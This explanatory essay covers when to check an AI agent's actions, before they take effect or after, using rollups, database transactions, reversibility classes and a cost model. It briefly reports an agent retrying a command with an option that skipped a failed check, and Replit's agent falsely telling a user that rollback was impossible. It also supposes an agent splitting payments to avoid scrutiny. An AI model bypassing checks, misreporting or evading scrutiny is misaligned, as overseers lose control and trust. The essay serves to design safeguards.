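# Optimistic execution and upfront checking of AI actions

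## Checking before an action and checking after it

A computer system can require an action to pass a check before it takes effect, or let it run and check it afterwards. The first kind of check is called an upfront check, and the component that decides whether a proposed action may take effect is called a gate. In the second approach, which engineers call optimistic execution, the system lets the action proceed on the assumption that it is acceptable. The later check is called deferred verification. Designers of blockchains, processors and databases have long used both approaches. Anyone who runs an AI agent, an AI model that carries out tasks through software tools, now faces the same choice.

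Suppose a company asks an agent to arrange a training day. The agent edits the schedule and attendance list in a project folder, books a refundable room at a hotel, emails the thirty attendees, and pays the caterer. Consumer products already do similar work. OpenAI's December 2026 announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, describes an assistant that notices a price cut on a television its user recently bought and starts a refund request once the user approves. Users choose what the assistant may do on its own, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, so they have to decide which actions can run before anyone checks them. The company has to make the same decision about the agent's four steps.

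If the agent took the date from an old version of the schedule, the wrong date would go into the files, the booking, the emails and the catering order. A person who approved every step could catch the mistake at the first one, but the agent would have to wait for approval four times.

### Two kinds of rollup

Blockchain engineers have built one kind of system, the rollup, both with checks before an action and with checks after it. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, and computation on it is slow and expensive. A rollup runs transactions off the main chain and reports the results to it, so the main chain needs a way to keep false results out.

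An optimistic rollup accepts a posted result without proof. *Optimistic Rollups*, part of the Ethereum project's documentation, explains that a challenge window then opens, during which anyone can recompute the transactions and submit a fraud proof, which is evidence that the result is wrong. If the fraud proof succeeds, the rollup corrects its records and the operator who posted the result pays a penalty. If nobody objects in time, the result stands. One honest checker is enough, according to *Overview of BoLD*, part of the documentation for Arbitrum, a working optimistic rollup. But StarkWare, a company that builds the rival kind of rollup, points out that there has to be at least one, because a result that nobody challenges is treated as approved.

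A validity rollup accepts a result only with a validity proof, a cryptographic proof that the rollup computed the result by the rules. Withdrawals to the main chain go through as soon as the main chain has verified the proof, as *Zero-knowledge rollups* explains in the same documentation. However, somebody has to generate a proof for every batch of transactions, even if the batch is honest.

In an optimistic rollup, people can build on results that nobody has confirmed, and if a result proves false, the rollup reverses everything that depended on it. The rollup can't reverse a withdrawal once the money reaches the main chain, so it holds withdrawals until the challenge window closes, after about seven days.

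### Commit, rollback and residue

The training day has a boundary of the same sort, and it runs between the project folder and everyone else.

If the folder is under version control, the company can restore the exact earlier files, which is called rollback. The edits have already run, but they are provisional while the company can still roll them back or make up for them. An effect commits when it becomes final or visible outside the system. *Cordon* (2026), a design that treats an agent's tool calls as transactions, separates local changes from external effects on this basis. Local writes and deletions can be reversed, but only within the transaction that contains them. A message or network request may become irreversible when the system releases it. *Cordon* does not treat every external effect as dangerous, but it requires the component that makes the commit decision to determine whether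 the effect is still held back, whether the agent had authority for it, and whether the information behind it is valid.

The hotel booking commits as soon as the hotel records it. The company cannot roll it back, because it does not control the hotel's records, but it can cancel. Cancelling is compensation, a second action that offsets the first without erasing it. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) gives two examples that closely fit the training day: cancelling a booked ticket for a fee, and sending a correction after a mistaken email. Residue is any harm or trace that remains after rollback or compensation, which for the room might be a cancellation fee or another guest whom the hotel turned away. A committed effect can therefore still be provisional, as the booking is until the cancellation deadline.

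Emails vary more in how far their harm can be undone. If the agent sent thirty people the wrong date, a correction fixes most of the problem but leaves some confusion and an extra message in each inbox. If it attached the salary list to the invitation, a correction can't make the recipients forget what they read. The second email is irreversible, meaning that no available rollback or compensation can remove its harm, even though the agent used the same tool in the same way. The payment to the caterer is also hard to classify. Zhai and colleagues class a settled financial transaction as irreversible. In practice, an honest caterer would probably return the money, but if the account number came from a forged invoice, the company has nobody to ask for a refund.

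Zhai and colleagues studied users who change their minds mid-task, but an error found late puts the agent in the same position. They argue that improving the model or its planning can't make an action easier to undo once the agent has taken it. Only changing the tools or the workflow can do that, for instance by adding a cancellation function or moving irreversible steps towards the end. This seems right, though a better model would make fewer mistakes, so the company would need to undo actions less often.

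The wrong date also shows why the company cannot treat each step separately. It can restore the schedule in seconds and still have a room, thirty invitations and a catering order for the wrong day. An optimistic rollup avoids this because everything that depended on the false result is still inside the rollup, whereas an agent's later steps often take effect outside the system that can be rolled back. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory and state over long periods, recommends linking every external effect to the records that justified it, so that when a record turns out to be bad, somebody can list the effects that need compensation. Only 27 of the 435 works that the survey coded expose any rollback mechanism. The survey covered research, not commercial products, so the figure doesn't measure what a company can buy, but it is a reason to test for rollback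 before relying on it.

### A gate between an AI system and the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of designs in which a verifier must approve every output of an AI system before it can affect the world. The verifier uses a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. Approval requires a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof that the system meets the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it will not. The reason for requiring such a guarantee is that testing can find failures but can't show that none are left. The paper cites ChatGPT, whose safety precautions users got around within a day of its release, even though OpenAI had evaluated it for months.

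The word "gatekeeper" comes from Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of a programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In the programme's workflow, the main check happens before deployment. A proof checker examines a certificate about a whole AI system, such as one that balances an electricity grid, and the operators deploy the system only if the certificate holds. The verifier in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* can also work while the system runs, checking each output before it takes effect.

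For the training day, such a gate would need rules for both the payment and the email. It is easy to write a rule that payments go only to suppliers on the approved list and never exceed the invoice. It is harder to write a rule that the email must do no harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in the case of a chatbot that should never give harmful advice, since whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on all sorts of facts about the world. One remedy they discuss is a conservative specification, which is sufficient for safety but not necessary for it. The gate then lets through only what meets this stricter standard, so by design it will make some false rejections, which are refusals of acceptable actions, such as emails that would have done no harm.

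False rejections and waiting both hold up work, and the people affected look for ways around the checks. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a costly safety measure creates an incentive to disregard it, and they call the cost a "safety tax". They suggest that developers could bear much of this cost once, by building specifications and verification methods that later systems reuse. That is a good answer to the expense of building checks, but it does less to reduce the delays for an agent that has to stop for a check two hundred times in an afternoon.

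Using a simplified game-theoretic model, Dalrymple roughly estimated that rival developers could agree internationally to use superhuman AI only behind quantitative guarantees if the gatekeeper plan reached its goal in under fifteen years and delivered more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value along the way. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple attributed a change in the programme's funding to frontier models improving faster than expected, and said that conviction in the vision was unchanged. In version 2.0 of the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann wrote that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely, and that the programme now concentrates on verification tools and on making society more resilient. Neither the model nor the programme's change of direction tested whether people would tolerate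 a working gatekeeper.

Better evidence on that comes from programmers. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, traditionally asked its user for permission before it ran a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts, 62% of users have either switched the prompts off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. The approval rate alone proves little, because most of the commands are probably safe, but the bypassing is stronger evidence. Users do care what the agent does, since they reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval. The number of small requests seems to wear them down. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped about 17% of clearly dangerous commands early in a session and about 5%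 after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures in support of its own automated replacement for the prompts. The testers were also not working on their own code, so real users might be more careful, although the bypass figures do describe real users.

The replacement is an automated gate, and its designers had to decide how many false rejections people would tolerate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that a fast first filter, which leans towards blocking, stopped 8.5% of harmless calls in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff. When a slower second stage reviewed the calls the filter had flagged, the rate fell to 0.4%. In a session of 200 harmless calls, that would reduce wrongful stops from about seventeen to about one. But the second stage also let through more actions that should have been blocked. On a small set of 52 real actions that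 had overstepped what the user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. Agents, like people, can also bypass a gate. Anthropic describes an incident in which a deployment command failed a preliminary check and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.

### Letting the check come later

Deferred verification is one way to cut the delay, and Claude Code already uses it for some actions. File edits inside the project folder skip the automated check because the user can review them later through version control. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder must pass the check first, unless a narrow rule already allows them. OpenAI's developer guide, *Guardrails and human review*, offers a similar choice for checking a user's request. The main agent can wait for the check to finish, which suits cases where starting is too costly or too risky. Or the check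 can run in parallel with the agent, which suits cases where a fast response matters more than avoiding work that the developer throws away if the check fails. The guide recommends pausing for human approval before side effects such as cancellations, edits and shell commands. The two companies treat edits differently, most likely because Anthropic's exemption covers only a folder where the old version is easy to recover.

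The only gain from deferring checks is that the agent keeps working in the meantime. Somebody still has to check the schedule, the booking, the email and the payment, and some errors will stand uncorrected between the action and the check. For each step, then, the company has to decide how long an error can go unnoticed. A wrong date in the schedule can be found any time before somebody relies on the file, and one in the hotel booking any time up to the last day of free cancellation. A wrong date in the email has to be found before the first recipient buys a train ticket, and nobody at the company will know when that happens. A payment to a forged account has to be caught before the bank settles it.

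## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

How long an error can safely go unnoticed depends on what people can still do about it once they notice. In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) applied a similar test to database transactions, which are groups of changes that must either all take effect or all fail. He divided the actions in a transaction into three kinds. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, need no undoing if the transaction fails. Protected actions, such as changing a database record, are those the system can and must undo if it fails. Real actions, such as operating a cash dispenser or an airplane wing, cannot be undone.

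When the system performs a protected action, it logs enough to restore the old value. For a real action, it only records what to do until the transaction commits, and then performs it. Gray compared the log to the string Theseus unwound in the Labyrinth, which led him back to the entrance but didn't undo the Minotaur's death.

The scheme didn't work well for a travel agent who spends days booking flights and cars and may then have to cancel them. Gray therefore added another kind of action, one that a compensating transaction can offset. He proposed that the system record the details of the compensation when the original action runs. Where no automatic compensation exists, he suggested, the system might just send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

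### Four classes for an agent's actions

With small changes, Gray's divisions give four working classes for an AI agent.

| Class | What the company can do | Example from the training day |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Keep the effect from leaving the system until somebody has checked it | An invitation saved as a draft |
| Roll back | Restore the exact earlier state | An edit to the schedule, under version control |
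| Compensate | Offset the effect at a known cost | A room with a cancellation fee |
| Irreversible | Nothing that removes the harm | A sent invitation with the salary list attached |

An effect can be held back only before it commits, so an action can change class. The company can stop an invitation while it is in the drafts folder, but researchers disagree about whether a correction would be enough once the agent has sent it. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, while *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), a system that enforces classes like these, treats it as irreversible. Irreversible is the better default, because whoever labels the email tool can't know what the agent will attach.

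To label an action, the company lists everything the action will change and everyone who will see the change. It then classifies each effect and gives the action the class of the worst one. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses this rule in a labelling scheme for agent tools and sets three conditions for exact restoration. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. The person or agent responsible must already have the authority to write it back without anyone else's help. No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The schedule edit meets all three conditions until an attendee opens the shared folder and reads the wrong date.

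The cost of compensating for an action has to be limited and known in advance, so the agent needs to read the hotel's cancellation terms before it books. Waghmare and Sufi have a separate level for effects that are hard to recover from, such as changes to access rights, or anything that only another person can fix. In a scheme with four classes, it is safer to classify these as irreversible until that person has agreed to help. Unlabelled actions also count as irreversible.

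### A formal definition

In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) express reversibility as a probability. Suppose an agent takes action a in state s. Let R(s, a, k) be the highest probability, over every way the agent could behave afterwards, that the system returns to s within k steps. The action is reversible to degree q within k steps if R(s, a, k) ≥ q. With no limit on the number of steps, an action is reversible if this probability is 1 and irreversible if it is 0.

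For instance, if the agent deletes the attendance list, and restoring it takes three steps using backups that work 95% of the time, the deletion is reversible to degree 0.95 within three steps and to degree 0 within two. The company has to choose k and q according to how soon it needs the list back and how sure it needs to be.

This definition can mislead because restoring a state doesn't necessarily remove the harm. If the company could delete the salary email from every inbox, the mail system would return to its earlier state, but thirty people would still know the salaries. The state could be defined to include their knowledge, but no mail server has a record of it. Any usable definition of the state has to leave something out, because time passes and, strictly speaking, no complete state ever returns. The definition is also based on the best possible route back, even if the agent lacks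 the permissions to take it.

Undoing an action can also do harm. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on text files that an agent had edited and another person had then edited in a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy always brought back the original file, which the formal definition counts as a perfect rollback, but it also always erased the other person's work. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, removed only the agent's edit. When both edits touched the same line, the merge made no change and left the decision to a person.

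### Attempts to learn what is reversible

The formal definition comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Researchers wanted agents to avoid dead ends without a list identifying them. In a 2017 puzzle from DeepMind, the agent could take a short route that pushed a box permanently into a corner, or a longer one that left the box movable. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues identified a problem with simple penalties for such moves, which miclchen describes in *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*. The penalty reaches its maximum after the first irreversible action, so the agent has no reason to be careful about the next. The group's alternative, relative reachability, penalises an agent by how much it has reduced its access to other states, so further damage increases the penalty.

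Grinsztajn and colleagues estimated reversibility from the order of events. They trained a classifier to predict which of two moments in an agent's experience came first. If the order is easy to predict, the change between them probably can't be undone. The agent could then receive a penalty for such moves, or a filter could reject them before the agent acted. The method can wrongly classify a habitual move as irreversible, since an agent that always visits one room before another may still be able to go back. To reduce this risk, the researchers relied on agents whose behaviour kept changing and stayed partly random.

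Later work found new uses for the idea and more faults in it. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trained a reversibility classifier so that an agent could recognise when it was stuck and needed a person's help. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticised the 2021 method for judging only over a fixed time window and for applying one threshold everywhere, and added an explicit rollback step. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) pointed out a more basic problem, that a classifier relying on temporal order can't distinguish an object that is permanently lost from one that is harmlessly at rest. An object that has fallen out of a robot's reach lies still, so each moment looks like the one before.

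Shaik and Venkataraman's test saves a simulator's state, searches for a way back to that state, and then restores it. A company can do this with a copy of its files, but it can't copy the hotel or the thirty attendees, so somebody still has to label the tools that affect other people.

### Hard cases

Reading a password changes nothing, so the read alone doesn't need to be undone. But if the agent then sends a message, the message may include the password, and even a web request can carry data out in its address. Waghmare and Sufi deal with this by tracking the session. Once the agent has read any data, they treat every call that could send data out as irreversible unless its destination is on an approved list.

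They replayed this rule on 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 of the runs, an attack had succeeded and they could tie it to a particular action. The rule would have held that action for approval in all 29, while a simpler rule that separated reading from writing would have held it in 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the rule would have produced 1,904 requests for approval, only nine more than the simpler rule. All eleven extra catches came from treating web requests as a possible leak, so they show the value of that one decision more than of the whole scheme.

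Some undo options expire. According to miclchen, Gmail allows thirty seconds to take back an email, and Google Calendar keeps deleted events for thirty days. Labels for such actions need a deadline. The hotel booking might be "compensable until noon on Friday, irreversible afterwards", and if nobody will check it before then, the company should treat it as irreversible from the start.

People often assume that deleted data has a backup. When Replit's coding agent deleted a live database in 2025, it wrongly told the user that rollback was impossible, and an agent can just as easily say wrongly that rollback is possible. Under Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, a deletion or overwrite counts as restorable only if the system has confirmed a saved copy before the call. If the copy fails, the action returns to its stricter class. In their file tests, no edit went ahead when the copy was unavailable.

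Reversible steps can also add up to an irreversible result. If the attendance list exists in two places, deleting either copy is reversible while the other remains, but deleting both is not. Labels assigned to each step in advance would miss this. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores a sequence of actions by its least reversible step and updates its record of the current state at every turn. Of the two, the updates would help here, provided someone had written a rule that made deleting a file depend on a surviving copy.

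Small risks accumulate in the same way. Shaik and Venkataraman multiply together the chances of avoiding an unrecoverable mistake at each step. By that calculation, an agent with a 1% risk per step has about a 13% chance of completing 200 steps without such a mistake.

A single tool can belong to several classes. A shell tool, for example, can list the files in a folder or erase them. Waghmare and Sufi label each tool by the worst thing it can do, then write rules that lower the label for specific, recognised inputs. They advise against lowering it merely because the input contains no dangerous word. A database query that starts with SELECT, the usual command for reading, can still call a function that changes data.

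The same input can have different results on different machines. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab and restored it, unsaved text in a plain text box came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. All three browsers lost unsaved text in a rich-text editor.

### How often agents take irreversible actions

The best available figure comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which found that 0.8% of tool calls made through the company's public API, which developers use to build on its models, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent making 200 calls in an afternoon would take one or two irreversible actions on average. Anthropic's charts of this traffic use a random sample of 998,481 calls, and Claude classified each call from its context.

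That average probably understates the figure for an office assistant. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, and because Anthropic sampled calls and not deployments, agents that edit files repeatedly had extra weight. The classifier also assessed each call separately, so it couldn't detect a harmful combination like the two deletions. However, some of the riskiest calls may have been tests with no real effects, which could make the average too high. The data ends in early 2026, and Anthropic expected agents to spread into fields with higher stakes.

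Counting tools gives a very different number. In Waghmare and Sufi's draft registry, 115 of the 536 tools (21.5%) are labeled irreversible, while 62% have no external effect. This is compatible with Anthropic's figure, since an agent may have access to a payment tool all day and use it once. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) found that tools for taking action, as opposed to perceiving or reasoning, grew from 27% of tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Many of those actions are easy to reverse, so the trend shows that agents are changing more things, but not how many of the changes are permanent.

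### Who should assign the label

Models are fairly good at spotting dangerous tools when they have time to read the code. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, had two models label tools as destructive or not, with a third model settling disagreements. A tool counted as destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Two people then labelled a sample of 60 tools without seeing the models' answers. On the 56 tools they felt sure about, they agreed with the models 51 times. In all five disagreements, the models had labelled a tool destructive and the people had not. The sample is too small to rule out that models occasionally label a destructive tool as safe.

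Finer distinctions produce much more disagreement. Sufi reviewed 150 tools from the draft registry, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed, and labelled 148 of them on a five-level scale. Of those labels, 75 matched the draft, 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. The draft had listed 31 of the 150 tools as fully restorable, but the review put only two in that class. The AI system's errors were not always cautious. For example, it proposed a "no effect" label for a browser search tool, missing an option that writes the results to a file. Neither study tested an agent labelling its own next action during a task, when it may have misunderstood the task or read a malicious instruction.

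For that reason the agent shouldn't make the final decision about how an action is classified. In *Atomix*, the software that connects each tool to the system declares the action's class, and Mohammadi and colleagues state that their guarantees depend on correct declarations. Kang and colleagues leave the labels to a human curator and ignore any model-drafted label until someone approves it.

Tool makers can label their own tools, but their labels are not sufficient because many are missing and others can be too lenient. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, lets makers add annotations that mark a tool as read-only or destructive. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found annotations of any kind on only 325 of 1,856 tools. Waghmare and Sufi compared makers' annotations with their own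 draft registry for 98 tools that the registry labels irreversible. For 14 of them, the annotations implied no effect or one that could easily be reversed.

The maker also can't know whether a particular company keeps backups or has a contract that allows refunds. The company running the agent does know, so it should set the label, using the maker's description as evidence. It can let the agent make a label stricter, but not more lenient.

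When the company is unsure whether an action can be undone, it should label it irreversible, because that mistake is easier to notice and fix. The agent waits for a check it didn't need, somebody gets annoyed, and the company can quickly correct the label. Wrongly labeling an action reversible goes unnoticed until somebody tries to undo one, and by then the agent may have relied on the same label hundreds of times. There are exceptions, because waiting can be irreversible too, for instance if the agent is trying to cancel the hotel ten minutes before the deadline.

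Still, strict labels also make users approve many calls to tools that aren't destructive. By default, the protocol counts a tool without annotations as destructive. Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen if 25 popular applications asked for approval on that basis. They paired each application with a sample of tools and found that the share of pairs in which a destructive tool could run without enforced approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. But among tools that their first filter had flagged but turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairs requiring user approval would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. People catch fewer dangerous commands as they see more prompts, so some of the added protection would be lost.

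Refusing such actions outright can also keep an AI from completing its tasks. Kang and colleagues used simulated customer service tasks to test a gate that blocked any change without a sufficiently reliable way to undo it. Average scores improved in eight of eighteen combinations of model and task type. For one of the stronger models, the score on retail tasks fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The scores measure task completion, so they don't show how much harm the gate prevented.

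A strict label can be relaxed if the undo works when tested under the conditions in which the agent will work. Waghmare and Sufi's draft registry listed a commit in Git, a common version control system, as fully restorable. The documented undo worked in an ordinary project, but when the agent committed in the middle of merging two versions of a project, it restored the files and lost Git's record that a merge was under way.

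## Calculating whether to check first

Even a tested undo takes effort and may leave some effects in place, while checking first delays actions and wrongly blocks some of them. If the company can estimate these drawbacks, it can work out whether to check first.

Suppose a system has one checker, which it can use before or after an action. Comparing the two options requires eight quantities, shown here with made-up values for a single action.

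| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the action is bad | 0.002 |
| m | Share of bad actions that the checker misses | 0.1 |
| f | Share of good actions that the checker wrongly flags | 0.02 |
| H | Harm from a bad action that nobody undoes | $5,000 |
| K | Cost of undoing the action | $1 |
| ρ | Share of the harm left after undoing | 0 to 1 |
| w | Cost of waiting for the check | $0.20 |
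| V | Value lost when the gate refuses a good action | $3 |

### One checker, used early or late

An action is either good or bad, and the checker either passes it or flags it, so there are four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Chance | Cost if checked first | Cost if checked later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good action, passed | (1 − p)(1 − f) | w | 0 |
| Good action, flagged | (1 − p)f | w + V | K |
| Bad action, caught | p(1 − m) | w | K + ρH |
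| Bad action, missed | pm | w + H | H |

Multiplying each cost by its chance and adding up the results gives the average cost per action. A missed error adds pmH to both columns, so it cancels. What remains is:

- Checking first: w + (1 − p)fV
- Checking later: p(1 − m)(K + ρH) + (1 − p)fK

With the illustrative values, checking first costs about $0.26: $0.20 for the wait, equivalent to about twelve seconds of an employee's time at $60 an hour, and about $0.06 for false rejections. Checking later costs about $0.02 if the undo is complete and about $9 if it removes none of the harm. Checking first and checking later cost the same when undoing leaves about 2.6% of the harm, or $132.

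The late check's figure assumes that after a false alarm somebody notices and repeats the good action, and that K covers the repeat. If nobody repeats it, the company also loses V, and a late check with a complete undo costs about $0.08, still well below $0.26.

With these numbers, a company can save money by sorting actions by whether they can be undone. Suppose 0.8% of an agent's calls are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, and the company can completely undo the rest. Over 200 calls, checking everything first would cost about $52, checking everything later about $19, and checking only the irreversible calls first about $5.

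Missed errors don't affect the choice of order, but they still cost the company an average of $1 per action. Halving the miss rate would save 50 cents per action, about twice what the company saves by moving the check on a fully reversible action from early to late. A company with a poor checker should probably improve it before worrying about when to use it.

The wait for a check varies enormously between checkers. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a gate that turns written policies into fixed rules, and reports an average decision time of three microseconds. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured about six seconds for a vote between two small models on a laptop, more than half of it spent loading the models. If waiting costs nothing, the break-even residue in the example falls from $132 to about $21. A check as fast as the *NOMOS* gate should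 therefore run first on most actions that leave any serious residue, provided somebody can write the rule.

### More than one kind of check

A company usually has several checks to choose from. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a controller that chose whether to run each action directly, verify it, try it in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system) or ask a person. The controller picked the option with the lowest sum of expected harm, computation and interruption. With this rule, 7.02% of simulated twenty-step tasks included a seriously harmful error. The figure was 14.75% for a gate that had the same options and computing budget but ranked actions only by how likely they were to be wrong.

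Most of the gain came from matching the check to whether the action could be reversed. When the controller had only verification, the rate rose to 15.53%. A simpler rule, which ranked actions by the chance of error multiplied by the harm, did slightly better than the full calculation at 5.82%, though it sent 45% more actions to a person. The simpler rule seems a good starting point for a company that can't estimate all eight quantities.

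However, Zhang and colleagues assumed how well each check works, including that human approval removes 96% of errors. The paid testers in Anthropic's study stopped at most about 17% of dangerous commands. If approval works that badly, the rules that rely on it most will lose much of their advantage.

It may also be better not to check at all. A check is worthwhile only if its result could change what the agent does. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to agents that rely on stored facts. In the paper's example, an agent has a customer's address from sixty days ago. It can send routine documents there without asking, because asking would be more trouble than a mistake, but it should confirm the address before shipping something valuable. In a simulated test, a gate that chose its checks this way spent 34% less on verification than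 a fixed policy with the same information, and neither approved a harmful action.

By the same principle, if an email can't be recalled, checking it after sending can only help with later actions, for instance by stopping a second batch.

Wang and colleagues also prove that with an imperfect checker, the agent should decline an action without checking if the possible harm is above a certain level, because even a pass wouldn't make the action safe enough. In the worked example, an action that passes still has about a 1 in 4,900 chance of being bad. If the action is worth $3 and nobody can undo it, it isn't worth taking even after a pass if the possible harm exceeds about $14,700. Above that amount, the company needs a better checker or a different way of doing the task.

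### The cheque threshold

*Building on Quicksand* (Helland and Campbell, 2009) illustrates this choice with a bank that keeps copies of its accounts on several computers. If each computer clears cheques on its own, two cheques can together overdraw an account before the computers compare records. If the bank checks every copy first, customers wait. The paper's example of a compromise is to clear a cheque on one computer if it is for less than $10,000 and check every copy if it is for more.

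Helland and Campbell call the local decision a guess. When a guess is wrong, the business apologises, either through software written for that purpose or by handing the problem to a person.

A dollar threshold makes sense here because consulting the other copies costs roughly the same for any cheque, while the possible loss grows with the amount. The worked example also gives a threshold, $132 divided by ρ. If nobody can undo the action, the company should check first whenever the harm could exceed $132. If undoing leaves only 1% of the harm, the threshold rises to about $13,200. Helland and Campbell didn't derive their $10,000 from a formula, and a bank would need figures for its bad cheques and recoveries to calculate its own threshold.

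Whether a mistake can be fixed matters as well as the amount. A bookshop can promise a Harry Potter book on the basis of one computer's stock count, because it can find another copy if the count is wrong, but it couldn't replace a Gutenberg Bible. The chance of error also matters, so a bank may let a customer in good standing spend a deposited cheque at once but hold the money for a less reliable customer. Helland and Campbell point out that the customer is more likely than the bank to bear the loss if the cheque bounces. A company deciding how freely its agent may guess should include in H the losses that fall on other people, or it will set the threshold too high.

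### Errors that share a cause

The formula evaluates one action at a time. If an agent might copy a wrong date into forty documents, the average total loss is still the sum of the average losses for each document, because averages add up even when the errors are linked. But the company may see no errors for months and then have forty to undo in one morning, with nobody free to do it.

Checking helps less when the agent and the checker are wrong for the same reason. Two checkers that each miss 10% of bad actions would together miss 1% if their errors were independent. Zheng and colleagues tested this with small models that had to decide whether to approve operations such as changing a database's structure. Some of the records the models read were out of date. Two votes from the same model reading the same source approved 74.2% of unsafe proposals. Using two different models lowered the figure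 to 62.9%. Basing one of the two votes on an independent source lowered it much further, to 33.3% with one model and 22.9% with two.

The benefit disappeared in a separate test on financial tables, where the models were too weak to use better evidence. But if the checker is capable, it is better to compare the training day's date with the hotel's confirmation than to ask another model to read the same schedule.

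An upfront check can also go out of date before the action runs. In 36 trials of a live test, Zheng and colleagues changed the database after the last check. Every gate that relied only on models' votes let through the same twelve unsafe actions. A guard that checked all the conditions in the same transaction as the action let none through. If the target system can't do this, the upfront check's miss rate has to account for changes that happen while the agent is waiting.

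### An attacker who picks the moment

The chance of error, p, is an average over ordinary use, so it may not hold for an attacker. Somebody who knows about a $10,000 threshold can present ten $9,900 cheques, each to a different copy of the accounts. An agent that wanted to avoid scrutiny could likewise split a large payment into small ones.

Zhang and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when they derived a statistical limit on the average harm from actions that run unchecked. The limit applies to the average across all such actions, but not to the average within a smaller group selected from them, which may contain most of the harmful ones.

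One remedy is to apply the threshold to a running total. However, when Zhang and colleagues gave each simulated task a total risk budget, the share of tasks with serious harm rose from 7.02% to 11.82% with the same amount of computing. Once the budget ran out, the controller used its checks on low-risk actions late in the task. The simulation had no attacker, so it did not measure how well the budget protects against one. A running total is probably best kept for things an attacker can split up, such as payments and messages.

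The company can also use a higher p when an outsider can influence the agent, for instance after it reads an email from a stranger. With the illustrative values, and if bad actions can be completely undone, checking first becomes the better choice once about a quarter of the actions are bad.

### Harm too large to average

A one-in-ten-million chance of losing $1 million costs ten cents on average, which is less than the $0.26 for checking first. But if that loss would close the company, the savings from skipping other checks can't make up for it. Wang and colleagues therefore add a separate rule to their gate that blocks an action if the probability of a loss above a set size exceeds a fixed limit, even when the average loss is acceptable. Someone still has to choose the limit, and very small probabilities are hard to estimate from a few thousand past actions.

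A company may also have too little incentive to avoid large harms. If it owns $1 million and its agent does $50 million of damage to other people, it can lose only that $1 million. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, considers when the law should prevent an act and when it should punish one afterwards. In his example, an act brings a person $50 but has a 10% chance of causing $1,000 of harm. The threat of paying for the harm deters that person only if they have at least $500 to lose, because with less than that, their expected payment is smaller than their $50 gain.

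Shavell concludes that prevention becomes more attractive when penalties are too small or too unlikely to deter harm. So a company deciding when to check an AI agent's actions will be poorly guided by its own cost comparison if the worst harm would fall on outsiders and exceed what the company or its insurer could pay. In those cases, a regulator or customer has good reason to insist on an upfront check even if the company's figures favour a late one.

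### Undo costs that grow

K is a single number in the formula, but it usually rises the longer an error goes uncorrected. In an example from Helland and Campbell, a customer deposits a $100 cheque and the bank adds the money to a balance of $1,000. When the cheque bounces, the bank deducts $130, including a fee. If the customer has already spent the full $1,100, the deduction overdraws the account.

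In the worked example, checking first becomes cheaper once undoing an action costs more than about $12, even if undoing it leaves no harm behind. If every later step that relies on the action adds $1 to that cost, eleven steps are enough to make checking first cheaper. Most of the extra cost comes from false alarms, because the late checker flags about eleven good actions for every bad one it catches. Rechecking each alarm before undoing anything would therefore save a lot of work.

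Kang and colleagues' method works out the recovery steps before an action runs, so the company can estimate their cost. That estimate holds only for a while, so the company also needs to know how soon the late check will detect a problem. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 9,429 records of coding agents. A filter with 847 rules eventually caught 86% of the agents that went wrong, but it was no better than random timing at flagging them soon after the first wrong step. A company that knew only the 86% figure would badly underestimate K.

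### Late checks with more evidence

The formula also assumes that the checker is equally good early and late. A late checker can often see more, such as the hotel's reply or the finished document. In *HINTBench* (2026), the best model scored 80.34 out of 100 at telling safe from unsafe agent runs when it saw the complete record. On runs cut off after the first risky action, the best score was 64.43, and the model too often labeled them safe.

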